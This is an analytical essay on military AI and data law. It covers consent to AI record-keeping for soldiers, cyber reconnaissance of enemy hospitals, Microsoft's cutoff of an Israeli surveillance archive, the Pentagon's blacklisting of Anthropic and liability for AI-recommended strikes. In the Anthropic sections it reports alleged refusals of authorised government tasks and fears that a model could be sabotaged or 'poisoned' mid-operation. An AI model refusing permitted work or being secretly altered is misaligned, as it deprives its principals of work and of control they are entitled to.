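Information from the visit may also eventually be used in ways the patient did not agree to. The signed note becomes a permanent part of the health record, which is subject to the command exception. A soldier who agrees to be recorded may be thinking about a sore knee, but Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Royall, a deputy branch chief at the agency, calls the tool a first step towards using AI to "revolutionize warfighter readiness". A fair request for consent would mention that other people may be able to read the record.

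There is a good case that service members can consent freely to some things. They choose their own religion and spouse, and their doctor is normally outside their chain of command. Refusing a note-taking tool should have no consequences. But the pressure to agree grows when the request comes from someone who writes the member's evaluation or assigns the next posting. Military research rules therefore bar superiors from being present when researchers recruit their subordinates, and require an independent person to watch over the process in riskier studies that recruit people in groups. The agency's account of the recording software, where the stakes are lower, mentions no equivalent protections. A readiness tool that relied on "voluntary" access to therapy notes would need at least the protections used in research, and a guarantee that the commander could not see who had refused.

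Under section 1107 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, only the President may waive a service member's right to refuse certain investigational drugs. The waiver must relate to a particular military operation, and the President must put the national-security reasons in writing. Congress reserved this decision for the President in 1998, after regulators had allowed the military to give some drugs without consent during the 1991 Gulf War. In 2004 a federal judge stopped compulsory anthrax vaccinations because the Pentagon had neither the troops' consent nor a presidential waiver.

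Section 1107 does not apply to AI or to health records, and the difference is partly justified. Unlike an injection, a wrong readiness score can be reversed if somebody notices it. Commanders also need to know if a pilot has epilepsy. But when Congress doubted that service members could freely consent under military pressure, it moved the decision far above the commander who wanted the drug used. For ordinary health data, the commander who wants the information also decides whether the mission needs it, and the main check is a provider's willingness to refuse. It would be more honest to call this access without consent than to assume that people agreed to it when they enlisted.

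### Entering a foreign hospital's network

None of these American safeguards protects a patient in an enemy city. In the earlier hypothetical case, an AI system labelled a hospital's east wing a probable command post. An officer now proposes entering the hospital's network to check whether the wing contains patients. The hospital is the data custodian, but HIPAA does not bind it, and the officer will not ask its permission.

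In the United States, the Secretary of Defense has authority over military cyber operations. The rules for delegating that authority are partly classified, so outsiders cannot say who would approve one involving hospital systems. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber tools, so it would not settle the question either. The approver would need to know how the operation might affect patients as well as what information it might find.

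The law of armed conflict requires the parties to respect and protect medical units. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding 2017 study by legal experts invited by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, applies this duty to computers, networks and data that are integral to a medical unit's work. In the experts' view, nobody may attack these systems, or alter or delete a patient's data in a way that harms care, even if the operation is too limited to count as an attack. A hospital's network, like its building, loses protection if it is used for harmful acts and a warning is ignored.

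The experts thought the duty allowed reconnaissance that causes no damage and aims to find out whether someone is misusing a hospital for military purposes. The officer's proposal could qualify if the AI only reads a list of beds. But damage is hard to rule out in a network that runs old infusion pumps and scanners, which can fail when unfamiliar software probes them. The risk is harder to estimate when an AI agent explores the network and chooses its own next step. The approval should name the systems the agent may read, forbid changes, and require a person to watch the agent and stop it if necessary.

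The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the duty to protect hospitals extends to their medical data. States took a step toward this position in 2024, when the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent adopted by consensus a resolution on digital threats to civilians in war, including threats to medical services. States have still not settled what counts as a breach. Deleting a patient's blood type from hospital records plainly endangers the patient. Copying it does not affect current treatment, but people may avoid hospitals if they expect an enemy to read their files.

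The wartime rules on medical confidentiality only partly protect health records from being copied. Under Article 16 of Additional Protocol I, nobody may compel medical staff to give an enemy information about the wounded that the staff believe would harm the patients. The article does not expressly cover an intruder who takes the same information from a server, but a military that used the file to hunt the patient would still defeat the article's purpose. A military also may not base a strike on a name on a ward list, because wounded fighters who can no longer fight are protected from attack.

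States also disagree about whether civilian data counts as an "object" that armies must spare. Israel holds that only tangible things are objects, as did most of the Tallinn experts. France extends the protection to civilian content such as medical and bank data. Medical units have special protection in any case, so the disagreement matters less for a hospital's own records than for a database at a health insurer or billing company, which may not be integral to any medical unit. On the Israeli view, deleting that database would not in itself be an attack on a civilian object if it caused no physical harm, while on the French view the data would be protected.

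Outside an armed conflict, France and Britain could disagree about whether a joint team may enter the network at all, even if it reads one file and changes nothing. France considers that another state's intrusion into French computer systems can breach its sovereignty, whereas Britain has argued since 2018 that sovereignty is not a separate rule for cyber operations.

The officer should also decide beforehand what the bed list could prove. Forty patients listed in the east wing would be strong evidence against treating the whole wing as a headquarters. An empty list would prove much less, because hospitals also close wards when they run out of nurses.

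## Limits that companies set on military use of civilian data

Private companies may have a say in how armed forces use data collected from civilians without their permission, such as recorded phone calls. Armed forces now store such data on commercial cloud services and analyse it with commercial AI models, and suppliers attach terms of use to both. Microsoft enforced its terms against an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two of its restrictions, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

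### Microsoft and the archive of Palestinian phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Amnesty International describes a system that collected, stored, replayed and analysed millions of civilian calls from Gaza and the West Bank. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report*, Israel intercepted the calls with its own resources, stored them in a closed-off part of Azure and analysed the audio with AI.

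JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* reports a capacity of "a million calls an hour" and cites the Guardian for an archive of up to 8,000 terabytes. At that rate, the system could take in 24 million calls a day, or four to five for every Palestinian in the West Bank and Gaza. Collection on this scale doesn't require a list of suspects, and an officer who becomes interested in someone can listen to calls that person made months earlier.

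The unit reportedly used the data to support military operations (ChannelNews, *Microsoft Cuts Israeli Defence Services Over Gaza Surveillance*). It is not publicly known whether a recorded call led to any particular strike.

The military, as Microsoft's customer, was the data custodian. The callers it recorded had no part in its contract with Microsoft, and nobody asked for their consent.

Microsoft had already reviewed its work with the Israeli military after employees and the public raised concerns. In May 2025 it announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms, or that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). The company conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in government clouds run through other providers. Neither limit on its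 view explains why the reviews missed the archive, which was reportedly stored on Azure in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a formal review and confirmed that its standard terms prohibit storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services", including cloud storage and AI, to a unit within the ministry. Reuters (2025) described the evidence as preliminary. Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers* quotes Smith as writing that Microsoft does not provide technology "to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians" and that it applies this principle in every country.

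By the time Microsoft acted, seven weeks after publication, the unit had probably already moved the recordings. The Guardian's September article, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reports that the unit appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the first story. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. The unit lost a supplier, but nothing suggests that anyone deleted any of the recordings. The ministry also kept its other Microsoft products. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups asked Microsoft to suspend any business that contributes to grave abuses.

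In its May statement, Microsoft also said it gave the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages after 7 October 2023. The company approved some requests and denied others, so for a few weeks it decided case by case what a state at war could do with its technology. The Pentagon later accused Anthropic of wanting that kind of power.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The most detailed public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026.

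Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than its commercial customers. The Pentagon's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and the use of fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at first. While they were in force, it cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

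That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic objected to surveillance on the grounds that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could remove the objection about weapons, but they strengthen the one about surveillance because they can extract more from the same records.

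Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce its terms technically, so it would have had to learn of a breach from someone else, as Microsoft did. The limit on weapons did not cover decision-support systems such as Lavender, where an officer approved each name. War on the Rocks describes the military using Claude through Maven for targeting in Iran, which this limit therefore did not prevent.

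### The Pentagon's measures against the company

Hegseth's January AI strategy ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI services contract. On 24 February he met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise government systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Lin pointed out that these threats conflict, since one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential.

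In a public reply on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to comply. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company, even outside defence. He accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Formal notices under two procurement laws followed on 4 March.

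Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, and claimed that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later said this referred to a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. A commander has good reason to reject that arrangement, because an attack may leave no time to wait for a company's answer. But an offer to consider exceptions to two prohibited uses is much narrower than a role in approving operations.

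The warning about sabotage was not well supported in Lin's court. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and then argued instead that a future version might be "poisoned". Michael had also emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say that "we are very close here" on a contract.

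### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The law in the California case, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Under her ruling, the Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier.

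The law in the Washington case, section 4713 of Title 41, is broader. It covers "any person" capable of denying, disrupting or manipulating how the technology operates, according to *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article on the conservative opinion site PJ Media. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the designation under this law, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

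The vote was two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

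The judges applied different laws and emphasised different kinds of limit. Lin found that Anthropic's two restrictions were contract terms, which cannot stop a model from answering. The appeals court majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude. PJ Media reports that the appeal record included refusals of government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence.

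Those refusals are the strongest part of the Pentagon's case, because an officer who needs a threat assessment may have to go without it, even if the supplier meant well. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and they could reject one that refuses too often. Anthropic objects that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This is a fair worry, because almost any software supplier can change what its next version will do.

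The dispute was still unresolved in late November. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported that the government was also likely to appeal Lin's decision.

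Meanwhile, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but the rest of the government can use it. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation during the case. The judges contrasted "financial harm to a single private company" with court supervision of how the Pentagon obtains AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September officials expected to meet that deadline.

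Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. The limits he describes go well beyond the two restrictions that Lin found in dispute, though Michael may have been thinking of terms that Anthropic had already agreed to drop.

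### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In July 2026, OpenAI said in published principles that its Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The list appears to match Anthropic's, with the addition of high-stakes automated decisions.

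The definitions in OpenAI's contract may explain why the Pentagon accepted its exclusion of "mass domestic surveillance" but punished Anthropic for seeking the same one. If the term covers only surveillance that is already illegal, the exclusion adds no restriction beyond existing law and fits Hegseth's order that every AI contract permit any lawful use. If it also covers lawful analysis of data about millions of Americans, OpenAI has won a concession that Anthropic was denied. Amodei suspected the former. In an internal memo, he called the safeguards reported for OpenAI's deal "safety theater", but he was writing about a competitor on the day the Pentagon cut off his company.

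### The public rules beneath the contracts

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, sets the basic rules for American intelligence agencies. They may collect, keep and share information about "United States persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents, only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies follow DoD Manual 5240.01, issued in 2016.

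The method of collection determines who must approve it. If the police would need a warrant to use a technique, the Attorney General must approve its use for intelligence and find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Wiretaps inside the United States generally also need an order from a special court. An intelligence agency can approve less intrusive collection itself if this serves the agency's mission. When the amount or sensitivity of Americans' data raises special concerns, the agency's head or a delegate must decide.

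The manual has looser requirements for searching data that an agency already holds. Analysts must have a mission-related reason and keep the search narrow. Agencies must have written procedures for recording why someone searched unevaluated data for information about an American. Separate, stricter procedures govern intercepted communications, but for other data the manual does not generally require a judge or senior official to approve each search.

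Commercial data gets even less protection. The manual's definition of publicly available information includes anything the public can get "by subscription or purchase". Data brokers sell location records from phone apps, and those records can show that a phone is at a psychiatric clinic every Tuesday afternoon. HIPAA does not normally bind the broker. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought.

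The agency had imposed a real check on its own use of American location data. It kept the data in a separate database, and staff needed permission from its lawyers, compliance office and senior leaders to search it. It had granted permission five times in two and a half years. A 2024 framework from the Director of National Intelligence asked agencies to add safeguards for sensitive commercial data but did not require them to get a warrant.

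Anthropic's argument about outdated law is strongest here. An analyst used to have to search each person's movements, which limited how many people an agency could follow. A language model could summarize the records of every phone in the database, using only data the agency had bought legally. In a brief to the appeals court, two civil-liberties groups describe how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI tools to it (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

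### Less protection for foreigners

These safeguards mostly do not apply to foreigners abroad. An American intelligence agency can target a foreigner overseas without showing that the person is an enemy agent, as long as the collection serves a foreign-intelligence purpose. Executive Order 14086, issued in 2022, requires signals intelligence to be necessary and proportionate regardless of a person's nationality. It also lets people from approved countries, mostly in Europe, file complaints. But it does not cover data bought from brokers or bind allied armies.

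The companies' terms differ in the same way:

| Supplier | Surveillance ruled out | Would the terms rule out an archive of foreigners' calls? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, standard terms | Mass surveillance of civilians | Yes |
| Anthropic, Pentagon terms | Mass surveillance of Americans | Not under this limit |
| OpenAI, Pentagon terms | Mass domestic surveillance | Probably not under this limit |

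If an American agency had built the Palestinian archive, Anthropic's surveillance limit would have allowed the agency to analyse the calls with Claude. Anthropic's concern about collecting too much information applies equally to someone in Gaza, but its concern about gaps in American law mostly does not. Microsoft was the only one of the three suppliers to promise anything to people outside its customer's country, and it did not keep that promise until journalists found the archive.

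### What the defence bill would change

The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would do more to regulate weapons than surveillance, and its language on surveillance is vaguer than that of rival Democratic bills. The draft still takes substantial portions from one of those bills, by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, according to the Arms Control Association. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin also had bills on military AI.

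A vague clause, such as one requiring the Pentagon to respect Americans' privacy under existing law, would not settle the main dispute, because existing law lets the Pentagon buy their data. A more useful clause would specify whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyze purchased records of people it does not suspect of anything, who must approve each search, and how long it may keep the results. These terms would then bind every supplier, including those that never asked for a limit.

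### Should suppliers set limits at all?

Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued the government's case after the April ruling, writing that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. A company that can refuse surveillance for good reasons could also wrongly refuse to help defend an ally, and it can change its terms without public debate. The Pentagon also has to plan years ahead and cannot easily replace a model in the middle of a war.

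Much of this is right, and Amodei conceded the central point when he wrote that private companies do not make military decisions. But declining to sell something is different from deciding what the buyer may do. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth told him that the department had "many other vendors to choose from". If that was true, Anthropic had no veto, because the department could buy from a competitor, which is the ordinary remedy for an unsuitable supplier. A Lawfare commentary written before the rulings accepted that using Claude raised concerns about supplier reliability, but argued that the designation went beyond what the law allowed.

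The same competition limits what a refusal can achieve. Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its archive to Amazon, and the Pentagon signed with OpenAI. A supplier's refusal can delay a use, make it more expensive and draw public attention to it, which helps where the law has fallen behind, but it protects people only until another company accepts the work. Congress could protect Americans more reliably by regulating the searches themselves, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI.

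The argument that elected officials should set these limits is weaker for the people whose recordings are in the Azure archive. Most Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote for the Israeli government that recorded them, so they would have no more say over limits set by elected officials than over limits set by Microsoft.

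## Who answers when an AI-suggested action goes wrong

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon argued that decisions in war belong to the military, not its suppliers. When an attack goes wrong, though, several people and organisations may have to answer for it. The law sets a different test for each, and a mistake that ends an officer's career may not be a crime.

In this hypothetical case, an American decision-support system ranks an ammunition depot 14th on a list of 60 proposed targets. The record behind the proposal dates from 2018, but the depot closed in 2020 and the building is now a covered market. The software shows a record's date only on a second screen. An analyst spends 40 seconds on the entry and passes it without opening that screen. A military lawyer reads a summary that leaves out the date and raises no objection. The commander knows some records for the region are old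 but approves the whole list. A missile hits the market and kills 23 civilians.

The last column of the table is an estimate based on older cases, because there is no known court judgment on a strike that an AI system recommended.

| Who | Legal test | What someone must prove | Best defence | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Dereliction of duty | A duty to check the record's age, and a careless failure to do so | Neither training nor orders required the check | Reprimand, retraining or loss of the post |
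| Commander | War crime, or dereliction of duty | For a war crime, knowledge that the building was civilian or, on a wider view, awareness of a substantial risk; for dereliction, carelessness | An honest and reasonable belief that it was a depot | Reprimand or removal from command |
| Legal adviser | Dereliction of duty, or complicity in a crime | Careless advice, or deliberate help with a crime | The summary left out the date | Usually nothing |
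| Supplier | Negligence or a defective product, under state law | A fault in the software or service that helped cause the deaths | The Pentagon chose the design or made the decision | Long litigation, perhaps a settlement |
| State | Breach of the law of armed conflict | Its forces broke a rule | A reasonable mistake after every feasible check | A voluntary payment without admitting liability |

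### When a mistake becomes a war crime

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian buildings. For most crimes in the treaty, Article 30 requires that the accused intend the act and either intend the result or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They must also know the facts that make the act a crime, in this case that the building was a market. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked that intent or knowledge.

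The analyst and the commander meant to destroy the building, but they believed it was a depot. On the plain wording of the treaty, neither committed this crime, however careless they were. The Pentagon used similar reasoning after Kunduz when it reserved the term "war crime" for intentional acts. It was right that carelessness is not enough, but there is a serious dispute about recklessness, which means knowingly taking a substantial risk without justification.

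The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. ICC judges have mostly read Article 30 more narrowly. In the 2014 appeal of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, they required "virtual certainty" that the result would follow.

Human Rights Watch takes the wider view that serious violations are war crimes if committed deliberately or recklessly. The UN mission applied the same standard in its finding on Minab. Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have made a more convincing case. Even a convincing case for recklessness might fail the ICC's narrower test, and neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court.

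The choice of test matters a great deal for AI-generated target lists. Suppose the commander knew that one in 20 records described a place that had since become civilian, but didn't know which. The known risk for the market would then be 5 per cent, far below virtual certainty. But if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 60 targets was civilian would be about 95 per cent. A prosecutor who charged only the attack on the market would have to rely on recklessness, while one who charged the approval of the whole list could argue that the commander was almost certain to hit civilians somewhere.

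A court would probably not accept the second argument. A force whose records are 99 per cent accurate reaches the same 95 per cent chance after 300 targets, so the argument would make criminals of very careful commanders in any long war. A better question seems to be whether the commander had a good reason to take the risk. If new photographs would have taken a day and the depot was not going to move, a 5 per cent risk was a lot to accept.

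Prosecutors usually have to infer what a commander knew from what the commander did. Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, explains that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo thinks the failures at Minab were so obvious that it would be hard to argue the planners had not at least accepted the risk. The facts known in March, when Bo was writing, were not enough to support that conclusion. A person who never looks at a record's date may not have thought about the risk at all, which would be negligence. The later reports of bypassed warnings are better evidence that the planners accepted the risk.

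### The analyst and dereliction of duty

Dereliction of duty is a much easier charge to prove under American military law. It is an offence under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code for US forces. A prosecutor must prove that the analyst had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it. The failure can be wilful or result from culpable inefficiency or neglect, which includes ordinary carelessness. The maximum confinement for neglect is usually three months, or 18 months if the neglect causes death or serious injury.

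The analyst's responsibility depends largely on what the duty was. If a written procedure required analysts to check the age of every record, the analyst in the market case broke it. If the procedure only required them to compare the proposal with the record, the analyst did that, and the two matched. The analyst could also point to the workload. Reviewing 60 targets at 40 seconds each takes 40 minutes, so an order to finish within the hour would have left little time for second screens.

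Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, someone who tries hard but lacks the ability to do the job is not derelict. This exception for ineptitude might protect an analyst whom the command never trained on the software, and blame would then shift toward whoever put an untrained person in the post.

Prosecutors could also consider negligent homicide, which carries up to three years in prison, but they would have to prove that the killing was unlawful. They are more likely to leave the case to the chain of command. Prospect's *The US guided missile attack on a school in Minab* (2026) says that a formal 15-6 investigation, the type of Army inquiry used after that strike, can lead to disciplinary sanctions, but that it is doubtful any individual will face them. The reprimands and removals that followed Kunduz are a more realistic precedent for a mistaken strike.

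### The commander

An investigator would start with the commander's decision to approve the list. A long-standing rule protects commanders from being judged in hindsight. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted Lothar Rendulic, a German general, of one charge over the devastation of northern Norway because he had honestly judged it necessary on the information he had, even though the tribunal thought his judgment may have been wrong. In the market case, the commander can likewise say that every document on the desk described a depot.

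The defence is weaker if better information was easy to get. The commander knew that some records were old and could have checked the date with one click. Those facts probably support a finding of carelessness, and so of dereliction. They support a finding of recklessness only if the commander understood that the risk was substantial for these targets.

Command responsibility is a separate basis of liability. Commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they had effective control over those subordinates, knew or should have known of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. It therefore applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. The analyst in the market case was careless, which is not a war crime. The software cannot count as the guilty subordinate either, because a program has no criminal intent.

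Suppose instead that the analyst had seen stalls and shoppers in a recent photograph and passed the target anyway. That could be a war crime. A commander who learned of it only after the attack and did nothing could still be liable.

Command responsibility applies only when a subordinate commits a crime, and this limit matters more as software takes over the early steps of targeting. A general may know that analysts approve targets after 20 seconds and that one in ten is wrong. If each analyst honestly believes what the screen shows, the analysts commit no crime for the general to prevent, so command responsibility does not apply. The general could still be guilty of dereliction of duty, which does not require a crime by anyone else.

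American military law has no separate offence of command responsibility for its own troops, so prosecutors must use ordinary charges. At the 1971 court-martial of Captain Ernest Medina over the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the judge told the jury that it needed proof that Medina actually knew what his men were doing, and the jury acquitted him. Under that standard, a commander who avoids learning how an AI system performs faces less legal risk than one who asks.

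### The legal adviser

The lawyer in the market case only gave advice. Complicity under the Rome Statute would require proof that the lawyer meant to help with a crime, and such proof is very unlikely when nobody knew there was one. Dereliction is possible if the lawyer should have asked how old the intelligence was. A one-line question would have exposed the problem, and a lawyer who had seen the general warning about old records had good reason to ask.

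The lawyer's best defense is that legal advice depends on the facts supplied. That is fair if the lawyer had only a summary prepared by staff, but less fair if the lawyer could open the full file. The advice may also help the commander as evidence of an honest belief, but it does not make an unlawful attack lawful.

### The supplier after *Hencely v. Fluor*

A person who sues a software company in the United States normally relies on state tort law, the rules on compensation for harm. The company may reply that, because it was working for the military, federal law preempts (displaces) state law.

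*Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case, set out the main version of this defence. A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The government's contract required it to open outwards. The court held that a supplier escapes liability for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned the government about the dangers.

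A second defence came from the Federal Tort Claims Act, a 1946 law that lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence. The act keeps the government immune from claims arising from the "combatant activities" of its forces in wartime. This exception covers only the government, but several appeals courts had extended it to contractors under military command.

In April 2026 the Supreme Court ended that broad protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. In 2016 an Afghan employee at Bagram air base, a Taliban operative, detonated a suicide vest and severely injured Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier. The Army blamed Fluor, the contractor responsible for supervising the employee. The man had checked out tools he did not need and used them to build the bomb, and on the day of the attack he went unescorted for nearly an hour. The court ruled six to three that Hencely could sue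 Fluor, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, relied on an example from *Boyle*. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, state law can still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature, because the manufacturer can meet both requirements. The helicopter in *Boyle* was different because its maker could not obey both the contract and the duty that the father claimed.

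For the market strike, the result would depend on the contract and on what the families blamed:

- If the Pentagon specified a screen without dates, and the supplier delivered it and warned of the danger, *Boyle* protects the supplier.
- If the supplier sold its standard product and the contract did not mention dates, the case looks like the air conditioner and can probably go ahead.
- If the contract required an alert for old records and the supplier left it out, the supplier is in Fluor's position.
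- If the real complaint is that the commander should not have attacked, the supplier can argue that this was the military's own decision.

Software will produce many disputes between the second and the fourth. The Pentagon tests a system, accepts it and keeps using it, so a supplier could claim that the military approved every feature. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Refuses to Extend ‘Battlefield Preemption’ Defense*, Fluor may similarly claim that the government expressly or tacitly approved much of what it did. If accepting a product counts as approving its flaws, *Hencely* will help few people harmed by targeting software.

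How the platform was configured also matters. Bo writes that targeting platforms let military planners choose their data sources and can flag old data, so failing to set them up properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. Responsibility would then move from the supplier to the officer who chose the settings. Palantir's work on new checks after Minab makes it doubtful that every version had such alerts, so an investigator would have to establish what the version used could do.

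Being allowed to sue also does not guarantee compensation. The families still have to prove that a visible date would have changed the decision, and the commander might testify that it would not. Justice Samuel Alito warned in his dissent that contractors will blame the military at trial, demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders. A company that made targeting software would have strong reasons to do so, and the government could try to withhold the evidence as a state secret. Hencely was an American soldier, whereas families abroad would also face arguments about which country's law applies and whether a US court should hear the case.

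In Task & Purpose's *Military contractors no longer have ‘immunity’ to lawsuits brought by troops*, retired Army lawyer Franklin Rosenblatt says much now depends on the law of the state where someone sues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*, the Supreme Court's decision also overturned the approach of other appeals courts, and Congress could step in or leave the courts to develop the law. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that contractors will rethink their prices. The Pentagon may therefore pay for some of this liability in advance through more expensive contracts.

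### The state and voluntary payments

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if nobody can identify the person at fault. The claimant must show that the conduct was the state's and that it broke an international obligation. The conduct is easy to attribute to the state here because the analyst and the commander were acting as members of the armed forces. The claimant can show a broken obligation without proving a crime. If the United States could feasibly have checked the building and did not, it broke its duty to take precautions.

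Lawyers disagree, however, about whether a state breaks the law when its forces attack civilians through an honest and reasonable mistake. The United States would have a strong defence if the depot had become a market the night before and recent photographs still showed crates of shells, but not if its forces had relied on a record from 2018.

A state that breaks the law must investigate, prosecute where appropriate, and make full reparation, which Human Rights Watch describes as including compensation and rehabilitation. These duties are difficult to enforce. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both consent. The families cannot sue the US government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which excludes claims that arise from combat or in a foreign country. AP notes that the UN mission's findings could eventually support cases in international courts,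 but the findings don't give any court jurisdiction.

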